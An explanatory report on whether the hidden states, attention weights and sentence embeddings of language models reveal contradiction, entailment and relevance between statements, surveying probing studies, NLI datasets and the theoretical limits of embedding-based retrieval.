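# Reading semantic consistency and relevance from the hidden states and attention of language models

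## What does it mean to read consistency or relevance from a language model?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow a given text. In doing so, it produces many intermediate quantities: vectors that represent each word in its context, and weights that determine how much each word's vector draws on the words before it. Researchers can record these quantities while the model runs, and have used them to predict grammatical structure, the truth of statements and, more recently, how one statement bears on another. This report is about whether these quantities show that two statements contradict each other, that one supports the other, or that one is relevant to the other at all. The question matters in practice because a system that answers from retrieved documents has to pick out the relevant ones and handle conflicts between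 them.

### Propositions and the relations between them

Strictly speaking, it is propositions that contradict each other, not the sentences that express them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* entry defines propositions as the sharable objects of belief and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. "Snow is white" and its French translation express the same proposition. But a language model receives only the words, and the same words can express different propositions. In an example from the entry, Smith in London and Ramirez in Madrid each believe that it is raining, and only Smith is right, so they cannot believe the same thing.

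A premise can make a hypothesis true (entailment), make it false (contradiction) or leave its truth undetermined (neutral). To build the SNLI corpus, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) asked about 2,500 crowd workers to write examples of each relation. Each worker saw a photo caption, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo ("There are animals outdoors"), one that might be true ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick") and one that was definitely false ("The pets are sitting on a couch"). The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs.

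These labels depend on common sense and on assumptions about what the sentences refer to. The dogs in the field contradict the pets on the couch only if they are the same animals at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking and neutral if they describe two. If every pair were assumed to describe a single event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would contradict one about eating a sandwich for lunch. Photo captions mostly avoid the problem, since both sentences describe one scene. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) extended the task to more abstract writing, such as government documents, and its annotators agreed more than its creators had expected.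 But in SNLI, all five judges chose the same label for only 58% of the pairs checked, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.77 for contradiction but 0.60 for neutral. Any classifier trained on such labels therefore learns a somewhat unclear boundary between neutral and the other labels.

A set of propositions is consistent if all of them can be true together. For example, "The shop is open" and "It is Tuesday" are consistent. Two propositions are consistent if they don't contradict each other, but a larger set can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is consistent. Any two of "Ann or Bob has the key", "Ann does not have it" and "Bob does not have it" can be true together, but all three cannot. A method that only compares sentences two at a time will miss this inconsistency.

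Relevance is the degree to which a text bears on a question or claim, whether for or against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a probabilistic version in its discussion of confirmation. Given the same background knowledge, evidence e confirms a hypothesis h if P(h | e) > P(h), disconfirms it if P(h | e) < P(h), and is neutral if the two are equal. Evidence that lowers the probability is therefore as relevant as evidence that raises it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims for checking against Wikipedia, includes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes. The sentence is highly relevant to the claim, though the two cannot both be true.

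"Neutral" in the three-way scheme is also a weaker condition than "neutral" in the probabilistic one. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" paired with a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. They advised annotators to answer "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships. But the sentence makes the claim less likely, so it is relevant even though it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

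| Hypothesis, given "Two dogs are running through a field" | Relation | Consistent with the premise? | Is the premise relevant to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors | entailment | yes | yes |
| The pets are sitting on a couch | contradiction | no | yes |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick | neutral | yes | yes |
| Copper conducts electricity | neutral | yes | no |

Search engineers define relevance more loosely. TREC is a long-running series of retrieval evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to its *Data* page on relevance judgements, a document is relevant if someone writing a report on the topic would use information from it, even a single short passage. This standard concerns topics more than claims, and experiments that borrow search data also adopt the standard.

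### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up a vector for each token, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector per token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. For m tokens and vectors of d numbers, a layer's hidden states form a table of m rows and d columns. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a 20-token text yields 640 hidden states, not counting the vectors looked up at the start.

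Layers add to the vectors they receive instead of replacing them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the update at layer l in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running sum x is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask what each component contributed to it. The feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the model needs it to relate one sentence to another.

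After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an output matrix with one row for each vocabulary token. This gives every candidate next token a score, or logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive probabilities that sum to one.

### Attention

Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. Stacked over all tokens, these form Q, K and V, and the head computes its attention weights as

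A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is now the length of a query or key, usually much shorter than a hidden state. The product QKᵀ holds one number for each pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, which is large when the two vectors align. Longer vectors tend to give larger dot products, and dividing by √d compensates for that. The softmax turns each token's row of numbers into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to one. The head then uses the weights to average the values, and a further matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

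In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a small example of attention using the text "refund order please". The query at "please" has dot products of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 with the three keys. Dividing by √2 gives 0.354, 0.707 and 0.141, and the softmax converts these to weights of 0.309, 0.440 and 0.251. With values (0.1, 0.8), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), the weighted average is about (0.502, 0.436), so the update at "please" mixes the values of all three tokens.

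Two features of this calculation matter for reading relevance. First, the weights in a row must sum to one, so a head distributes all its weight even when no earlier token is useful. Second, the queries and keys determine where a token's update comes from, while the values and the last matrix determine what the token receives, so a large weight on a small value vector may change very little. Zhang and colleagues, like many writers on the subject, describe the weights as the "relevance" of each token to every other. The word here refers to a match between two learned vectors, and experiments are needed to determine whether that match coincides with relevance to a claim.

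### The causal mask

Most current language models generate text from left to right, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A causal mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the attention score of every later token before the softmax, which makes that token's weight exactly zero.

Suppose a model processes "The lake froze overnight. Its water stayed liquid." and, in a separate run, "The lake froze overnight. Skaters crossed it at dawn." The first text contradicts itself and the second does not. At every token of the shared first sentence, and at every layer, the hidden states in the two runs are the same, because nothing from the second sentence can reach them. No classifier can tell identical vectors apart. In general, if sentence A comes before sentence B, no hidden state at A's tokens can encode how A relates to B, and the relation can be read only at B or later.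 Even B's first tokens may come too early: after "Its water stayed" the contradiction is still missing, and it arrives with "liquid". (A classifier at A can still beat chance if certain first sentences mostly come with contradictions in the dataset, but then it has learned about the dataset.)

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, show that averaging hidden states over a sentence can exaggerate how similar two sentences are when they begin alike. "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have the same states at their first three words, because those states can't depend on the words that follow. Their remedy is to give the model the text twice and use the states from the second copy, whose opening words can draw on the ending of the first. In Mistral-7B, the states over the repeated opening were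 typically closer to those of a sentence with a paraphrased ending than to those of one with a dissimilar ending. Similarly, if a prompt gives A, then B, then A again, it should be possible to read how A relates to B from the states at the second A. Using only the last token also avoids the problem in principle, but Springer and colleagues found that appending a single random token reduced accuracy.

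The rule holds only when the mask is in place. *Causal2Vec* (2025) notes that many models that turn texts into vectors for search start from a left-to-right model and remove the mask, so early tokens can use information from later ones.

### Linear probes

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers with no labels attached. The usual tool for finding out what it encodes is a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state h as input. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

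p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w has one weight for each number in h, and the weighted sum w·h measures how far h lies along the direction w. The constant b shifts the threshold, and the sigmoid maps w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1. If h = (1.0, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b is 1.0 and p is about 0.73. For three classes, such as entailment, contradiction and neutral, the probe has three weight vectors and uses a softmax instead of the sigmoid.

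To train a probe for contradiction, a researcher runs labelled pairs of sentences through the model, records h at a chosen token and layer, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the contradictions and low for the rest. The language model stays frozen. The researcher then tests the probe on pairs not used in training. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) follows the common procedure, training a separate probe for every layer on 80% of the examples and testing it on the other 20%. Without the sigmoid, the same formula predicts a quantity. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) used it to recover numerical scores from the hidden states at the tokens where those scores appeared, and the fit improved from early layers to late ones.

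Small choices in how the data is split can inflate a probe's score. With dozens of layers to try, one may do well on the test data by luck, so *LUMOS* (2026) chose its best layer on separate development data before scoring it on the test set. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) kept each image, its distorted copies and all questions about it on the same side of the split. For sentence pairs, the equivalent is to keep all pairs that share a premise on the same side.

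Papers in this literature often report AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. If two contradictions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-contradictory pairs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the contradiction scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.83. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a good AUC does not guarantee good yes-or-no decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, this probe would catch only one of the two contradictions.

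Balanced accuracy measures how often decisions are correct within each class, averaged over the classes. FEVER's training set has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted ones and 35,639 without enough information to decide. A program that always answered "supported" would have 55% plain accuracy on this set but only 33% balanced accuracy, the same as random guessing among three classes.

### Information that can be decoded and information that the model uses

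A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from a hidden state, but not that the model's output depends on that property. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, whether a picture contained a certain object. Probes on the residual stream could also recover the colours and number of the other objects with near-perfect accuracy, even though the correct answer didn't depend on either.

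The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model outputs also appears when the information would have helped the model. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer picked the right answer in 73.9% of trials on which the model had just given a wrong one, about 37 times chance. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) offers an explanation for a similar gap during training. Early on, the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B already separated singular from plural subjects, but along a direction that the model's output matrix did not yet use. A probe can learn to use such a direction on its own. A decodable property may also make up only a tiny part of the state, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found for phonetic information in the upper layers of a speech model.

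Some tests come closer than a trained probe to showing what the model uses. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) gives each layer two scores, one from a trained probe and one from passing the same state through the model's own output matrix with no extra training. The second score is closer to measuring use, but computing it doesn't alter the model's run. Activation patching does, by copying an internal value from one run into another and measuring the change in the output. In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) ran a model on a query with a relevant passage and again with an irrelevant one, then copied single components from the first run into the second to find which ones moved the answer from "no" towards "yes". Patching needs separate runs for each component, so researchers often use probes to shortlist components and patching to test them.

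### Where a relation might be read

Consistency or relevance might be read from four places. The simplest is the distance between two sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that each stand for a whole sentence. Here the model processes each sentence separately, so no attention passes between them. The model can also process both sentences in one text, and a probe can look for their relation in a joint hidden state at the second sentence or later.

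A less direct approach uses a probe for truth to score a claim alone and again after a premise, and treats the change in score as the sign of support or refutation. This is like comparing P(h | e) with P(h), if the probe's score behaves at all like a probability. The fourth place to look is the attention weights from a question or claim back to the passages before it. Reading them requires no training, but attention weights are never negative, so even a head that picked out the relevant passage perfectly would not show whether the passage supports or refutes the claim.

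## Does the distance between two sentence embeddings show whether the sentences agree?

Search systems use sentence embeddings because they can compute and store the vectors of millions of documents in advance, then quickly compare each new query with all of them. The drawback is that the query's vector and the document's vector can't depend on each other's text.

### From hidden states to one vector

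An embedding model computes a hidden state for every token and then pools these vectors into one. Mean pooling averages them. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's state, which under a causal mask is the only one that can draw on the whole text. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested a small DistilBERT-based model, which uses mean pooling and produces 768 numbers, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which uses last-token pooling and produces 2,560.

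The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6), which both have length 1, it equals the dot product, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

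Developers usually train a model further to make these cosines useful. In contrastive training, each example has an anchor text a, a positive text p that should end up close to it, and other texts that should end up further away. Over all candidates c, including p, the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σ e^(cos(a, c)/τ) ]

This is the softmax again, applied to similarities. The loss falls as the positive takes a larger share of the total. The constant τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. With τ = 0.05, the value Wikum and colleagues used, a candidate whose cosine is 0.1 higher gets about 7.4 times the weight.

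The choice of positives determines what closeness means. If the positives are passages that help answer a question, a passage that refutes a claim should end up near the claim, because it is relevant.

### A sentence, its negation and its paraphrase

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close. In one model, the original's similarity score was 0.82 with the paraphrase and 0.94 with the negation.

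Average results are less extreme than that example. Cao also took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and generated a negation of the first sentence in each pair. In the lowest-rated pairs, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner 99% of the time, which is unsurprising because a negation keeps the topic. In pairs rated as near-equivalent, the first sentence was closer to its paraphrase than to its negation 77% of the time. In a harder test, models had to pick the one true paraphrase from three candidates full of negations and antonyms. Eight general-purpose models averaged 59%, compared with 33% for guessing. Of three embedders built on large language models, one reached 82% and the other two stayed below 60%.

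Much of the difficulty comes from wording, because reversing a sentence's meaning often takes one word, while a good paraphrase may replace nearly all of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the overlap between each sentence and its variants as the number of tokens they shared divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. The overlap was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full rewordings. With 20 sentences and nine encoder configurations, the reversal was closer to the original than the rewording was in all 180 comparisons.

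Frias then compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original. The two best encoders now told them apart with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. These figures are rough because the test had only ten pairs per condition, but they count against the common belief that embeddings can't represent negation at all. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) gives more direct evidence from the text side of a model that matches captions with images. The paper subtracts the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" and finds that the differences point in similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. The negation is in the vector, but it is a fairly small part, and the cosine between two sentence embeddings combines it with everything else.

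Relying on embedding distance to detect changes in meaning can be dangerous. Frias audited a software guard meant to flag rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction. It raised an alarm when the cosine similarity fell below 0.60, but all 56 meaning-changing edits scored 0.83 or higher, so it caught none of them. One edit, which scored 0.96, changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it.

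### What one cosine cannot express

Better training might reduce these errors, but two arguments suggest that some would remain however good the training was.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, since cos(u, v) = cos(v, u), but entailment is not. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the reverse does not hold, because the animals may not be dogs. A threshold on the cosine gives the same result in both orders, so it must be wrong in one. This problem does not arise for contradiction or consistency, which are symmetric. The score can depend on order if the model encodes the two texts differently. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, for instance, takes an instruction before a query but not before a document, so one sentence can have two vectors and swapping the roles can change the score. However, there is little reason to expect an instruction written for search to make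 the score track entailment.

*SparseCL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) contains the other argument, which is that if A is similar to B and B to C, then A is similar to C, but A doesn't necessarily contradict C when A contradicts B and B contradicts C. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) gives an example in which A is "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010", B gives the figure as 1,400, and C is a paraphrase of A. Both A and C contradict B. If a high cosine is to mean contradiction, A and C must both be close to B and therefore close to each other, so the score marks two paraphrases as contradictory.

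If embedding A is similar to B and B is similar to C, A is guaranteed to be similar to C only when the first two similarities are high. This is because the angle between A and C can't exceed the sum of the angles from A to B and from B to C. If both of those pairs have a cosine of 0.95, the cosine between A and C is at least 0.80, but if both have a cosine of 0.7, it can be slightly negative.

A designer could also give contradictory sentences opposite directions, with cosines near −1, but this works only for two incompatible claims at a time. It works for the town because A and C are both opposite to B and so point the same way. Populations of 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 all exclude one another, however, and three vectors can't all be opposite to each other. The average cosine between pairs of n vectors can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). For eleven incompatible population figures that limit is −0.1,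 which is hard to tell from the 0 that two unrelated sentences might have.

Both arguments concern the cosine and leave open what a different calculation could recover from the same two vectors.

### Classifiers on pairs of embeddings

The oldest fix is to replace the cosine with a trained classifier. InferSent (Conneau and colleagues, 2017) encodes a premise as u and a hypothesis as v, then joins u, v, |u − v| and u*v into one vector. It trains a classifier on SNLI to label each pair from this vector as entailment, contradiction or neutral. |u − v| is the absolute difference in each coordinate and u*v is the product, so for the two vectors above they are (0.2, 0.2) and (0.48, 0.48). Sentence-BERT (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) uses the same scheme without the products.

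For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products in u*v. A classifier that receives these products separately can give more weight to the coordinates that carry negation. It also receives u and v in a fixed order, so it can treat premise and hypothesis differently, whereas the cosine is the same in either order.

Cao's repair, a minimal version of this idea, leaves the embedding model unchanged. It learns one weight per coordinate, with larger weights where paraphrases and negations differ most, and then computes the cosine. With 200 training examples, average accuracy on the three-candidate test rose from 59% to 74%. Because the model was unchanged, its vectors must already have contained the information that separates paraphrases from negations.

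### SparseCL and the search for contradictions

Finding contradictions in a large collection is harder than classifying a given pair. Xu and colleagues start from the idea that a contradiction changes one fact and leaves the rest alone, so in a suitable coordinate system the two embeddings should differ strongly in a few coordinates and hardly at all in the others. They measure this with the Hoyer sparsity of the difference, where d is the number of coordinates:

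Hoyer(u, v) = (√d − ‖u − v‖₁ / ‖u − v‖₂) / (√d − 1)

‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x, and ‖x‖₂ is its ordinary length. With four coordinates, a difference of (1, 0, 0, 0) scores (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1, and a difference of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores (2 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 0. Both differences have length 1, so if the embeddings also have length 1, the cosine between them is the same in both cases.

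Ordinary embeddings don't have such convenient coordinates. SparseCL therefore trains a second encoder with the contrastive loss, but puts Hoyer sparsity in place of the cosine, uses contradictions as the positives and similar passages that don't contradict the anchor as the hardest negatives. To search, it adds the two scores:

score = cosine from the original encoder + α · Hoyer sparsity from the new one

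The cosine finds passages on the same subject, and the sparsity term is meant to pick out those that disagree. The value of α is tuned on separate data. Before training, the median sparsity was 0.21 for random pairs, paraphrases and contradictions alike. After training, it was still 0.21 for random pairs, but had risen to 0.28 for paraphrases and 0.63 for contradictions.

Xu and colleagues used three test sets. ArguAna has 6,753 pairs of arguments and counterarguments from a debate website. For the other two, GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases and three contradictions of each passage taken from the collections MSMARCO and HotpotQA. Each paraphrase was a query, the contradictions were the correct results, and the other paraphrases stayed in the collection as distractors. The scores below are NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit to correct results the higher they rank in the top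 ten. All three rows use the embedding model BGE.

| Method | ArguAna | MSMARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.658 | 0.600 | 0.595 |
| Cosine after ordinary contrastive training on the same data | 0.687 | 0.564 | 0.562 |
| Cosine plus SparseCL | 0.704 | 0.909 | 0.967 |

The middle row is a fair test of the transitivity argument. Ordinary training helped on ArguAna, where the counterargument is often the most similar passage anyway, and hurt where paraphrases of the query competed with the contradictions. (One of the three models tested did improve on MSMARCO, from 0.603 to 0.651.)

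The gains in the last row are much less impressive than they look. Banerjee and Usbeck, who propose a rival method called MOLDCAST, replaced SparseCL's learned vector for each query with the average over all queries, so the sparsity term no longer depended on the query. SparseCL still kept 79% of its gain over cosine on ArguAna, 28% on MSMARCO and 63% on HotpotQA. A contradiction written by GPT-4 is often recognisable on its own, for example because it contains more denials, so a method that learns this style can detect it without comparing it with the query.

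Banerjee and Usbeck then built a test from real Wikipedia edits that had changed a fact. They put both versions of each sentence in the collection and made a query from each version by machine-translating it into German and back to get a paraphrase. Every sentence is the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another, so a score that doesn't depend on the query can be right at most half the time. Cosine similarity ranked the contradiction above the sentence that the query paraphrased in 1.2% of cases, SparseCL in 12.1% and MOLDCAST in 39.9%. The sparsity term alone ranked the contradiction higher only 44% of the time. Poor training is unlikely to explain these results, because the same training code reproduced SparseCL's published result on HotpotQA, although other settings might help.

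MOLDCAST represents each passage by several small learned vectors and adds the squared distances between two passages' vectors to their cosine similarity. Distance suits contradiction better than similarity does, because passages A and C can both be far from B and still be in the same place. However, the learned vectors mainly encode which numbers a sentence mentions, and the measured conflict between 6 and 7 is as large as that between 6 and 90. Since 61% of the test queries involved a changed number, much of even the best result here comes from detecting that change.

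Another option is to train the main embedding to separate sentences with nearly identical wording but different meanings. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) added negatives made by negating sentences or swapping roles, such as "the man bit the dog" for "the dog bit the man". The models separated negations better, but NDCG@10 on ordinary search tasks fell by 8–9% for three small models and 40% for a larger one. Training time was the same with and without the new negatives, so part of the drop may come from seeing fewer ordinary examples.

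Giving a model both texts at once avoids the trade-off. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-instruct, with both texts in its prompt and no extra training, handled negation much better than an encoder retrained to do so, though Llama is also far larger than the encoder.

### Can one vector represent every notion of relevance?

Cosine similarity seems better suited to measuring relevance than agreement, because a passage can be relevant to a claim whether it supports or refutes it. But Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that a search using embeddings of a fixed size can return only a limited number of different sets of passages.

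Suppose a collection has n documents with vectors of length 1, and for every possible set of k documents there should be a query vector that ranks exactly those k on top. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring relevant document must beat the best irrelevant one by at least 2γ. Take two different sets S and T, a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. The query for S must score i above j by 2γ, and the query for T must score j above i by 2γ. It follows that the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and since they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, there can't be too many of them. In d dimensions this gives

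C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and so d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for k = 2, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096.

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of people who each like fewer than 50 things, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes apples?". Exactly two profiles answer each query, and these pairs cover nearly every possible pairing of 46 profiles. The single-vector models struggled to place even 20% of the right profiles in their top 100, while BM25, a classic method that matches keywords, was almost perfect. When the search was limited to the 46 profiles, the best embedding model still placed less than 60% of the right ones in its top two. Gemini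 2.5 Pro, given these profiles and all the queries in one prompt, made no mistakes. BM25 depended on exact words, and its score fell by more than 89% when synonyms replaced the items in the profiles.

### Is dimension to blame?

The theorem doesn't explain these failures. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't imply that LIMIT needs a large dimension. For 1,000 different answer sets and γ = 0.1, the bound is log 1,000 / log 11, which rounds up to three dimensions, and the tested models had at least 1,024.

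Other replies show how few dimensions could be enough. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older result that 2k + 1 dimensions can represent any collection where each query has at most k relevant documents, which means five dimensions are enough for LIMIT. *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that 2k + 1 dimensions are also enough for cosine similarity to retrieve every possible set of up to k documents, whatever the size of the collection.

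These results don't contradict the theorem, because they require no minimum gap between relevant and irrelevant scores. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculate the gap that the 2k + 1 construction guarantees. For a collection of LIMIT's size, it is on the order of 10⁻²⁰, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve. They also show that k log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient, up to a constant factor, for the largest possible gap. This number grows slowly with the size of the collection, so embeddings of ordinary size can in principle serve very large collections as long as few documents are relevant to each query.

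That leaves learning as the likely obstacle. When Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar queries about other items, the share of right profiles in its top ten rose from near zero to at most 2.8%. S and colleagues trained a model on some of the LIMIT queries and tested it on the rest. Its score rose from about 1% to 40%, but it lost more than 40% of its recall on MSMARCO. When Wikum and colleagues also split the queries, Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned the training queries perfectly but ranked 6.8% of the right profiles for new queries in its top two.

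Wikum and colleagues also tested how well the best possible query vector would do with the document vectors unchanged. For each query, they used the correct answers to search for a vector that ranked those documents first. On nearly all of 20 datasets, the resulting vectors retrieved more than 95% of the relevant documents, even with the small DistilBERT model, while the models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than half. This doesn't show that the document vectors encode relevance that well, because a search that uses the correct answers can succeed even with random document vectors. If 50,000 documents had random vectors of 768 numbers each, the sum of any two would almost certainly have a higher cosine with those two (about 0.7) than with any other document's vector (at most about 0.2).

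Keeping one vector per token avoids much of the problem. This method, called late interaction, compares each query token with every document token, takes the best match for each query token and adds up the scores, so "apples" in the query can match "apples" in a long list. In a test by Wikum and colleagues, a trained model of this kind found 99.8% of the right profiles for new LIMIT queries. The method does not help detect agreement, though. Ralev and colleagues found that the same scoring improved search results but rated sentences with a negation or a role swap as nearly identical to the originals.

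## When a model reads two sentences together, can their relation be decoded?

The direct alternative to comparing separate embeddings is to put a premise and a hypothesis in one prompt and train a probe on the last token's hidden state to predict whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

### Probing for the three relations

Few studies have tested whether the relation between two sentences can be decoded from recent left-to-right models. Ramos Fernandez (2026), in *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, cites only two earlier probing studies of logical inference, both in a single language. The thesis uses SICK, a dataset of 9,840 sentence pairs available in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. For example, the pair "A woman is wearing an Egyptian hat on her head" and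 "A woman is wearing an Egyptian headdress" is labelled entailment. The thesis studies two models, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which was trained almost entirely on English, and Tiny Aya Global, a smaller model trained on many languages.

Each prompt asked the model to name the relation in one word. Ramos Fernandez recorded the state at the prompt's last token, trained a separate probe for each layer on 4,439 pairs, and tested the probes on 4,906 others. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 combines the share of its pairs that the probe finds with the share of the probe's guesses of that label that are right. Always guessing "neutral" scores about 0.25.

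| | English | Spanish | Dutch | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, probe on last layer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Olmo, its own answers | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Aya, probe on last layer | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Aya, its own answers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The probes scored low in the earliest layers, improved sharply and levelled off around the middle of the network. Ramos Fernandez also trained control probes on meaningless labels to see how much a probe could learn without any information about the relation. Each noun got a random label, and each pair took the label of its first noun. The control probes did better than the real ones until about layers 10 to 12. In Olmo's last layer, the real probes scored 0.26 higher than the controls in English and 0.14 higher in Japanese, so the controls still scored about 0.65.

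The probes did better than the models' own answers partly because they had thousands of labelled examples to learn how SICK's annotators use the three labels. The models also had to produce the right word in the right language. The prompt asked for the relation, and the probes read the state from which the model was about to answer, so the results don't show that either model works out the relation when it reads the same sentences for another purpose.

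Ramos Fernandez also tested probes on languages they had not been trained on. In Olmo's middle layers, probes trained on Japanese worked reasonably well on the other languages, but probes trained on the other languages did badly on Japanese. This may be because the English, Spanish and Dutch probes rely partly on shared script and vocabulary, which don't help with Japanese. Probes trained independently on those three languages had similar weights in the middle layers, with cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.6 when one of the languages was Japanese. However, the datasets are translations of the same sentence pairs, so this similarity may reflect a shared representation of the sentences' content more than of entailment.

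### Guessing the label without the premise

A probe at the end of the hypothesis can also use information about the hypothesis alone. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) retrained InferSent, the classifier on pairs of embeddings, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. On SNLI it chose the right label 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. It beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets tested, and on one of them it also beat the best published system that used both sentences.

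SNLI is especially vulnerable because its workers wrote a hypothesis to order for each label, and their habits left traces. A worker who needs a false caption may simply add a "not", for example. Poliak and colleagues measured such traces by the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

If 100 hypotheses contain a certain word and 90 of them are contradictions, a classifier that detects the word can predict "contradiction" and be right for 90% of them. A probe with 69% accuracy on SNLI may therefore be relying on such words without decoding any relation between the sentences.

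SICK looks better on this test, since the hypothesis-only model got 56.9%, the same score as always answering "neutral". A stronger hypothesis-only model might score higher, but this artefact is unlikely to explain an F1 of 0.90. But SICK has other shortcuts. According to Ramos Fernandez, the average word overlap between premise and hypothesis is 61% for entailments and 66% for contradictions, but only 36% for neutral pairs, and negation words are associated with contradiction. A classifier could label pairs with little overlap neutral and sort the rest by whether they contain a negation. It would need both sentences but not the meaning of either, and the random noun labels don't rule this out.

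Training the same probe on the hypothesis alone measures the artefact but does not remove it. Pairing every hypothesis equally often with a premise that entails it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither removes the artefact, because a classifier that ignores the premise can then only guess. Matching word overlap across the three labels likewise prevents a classifier from using overlap to predict the label. A simpler check on an existing probe is to replace each premise with a random one. If the predictions hardly change, they can't depend much on the premise.

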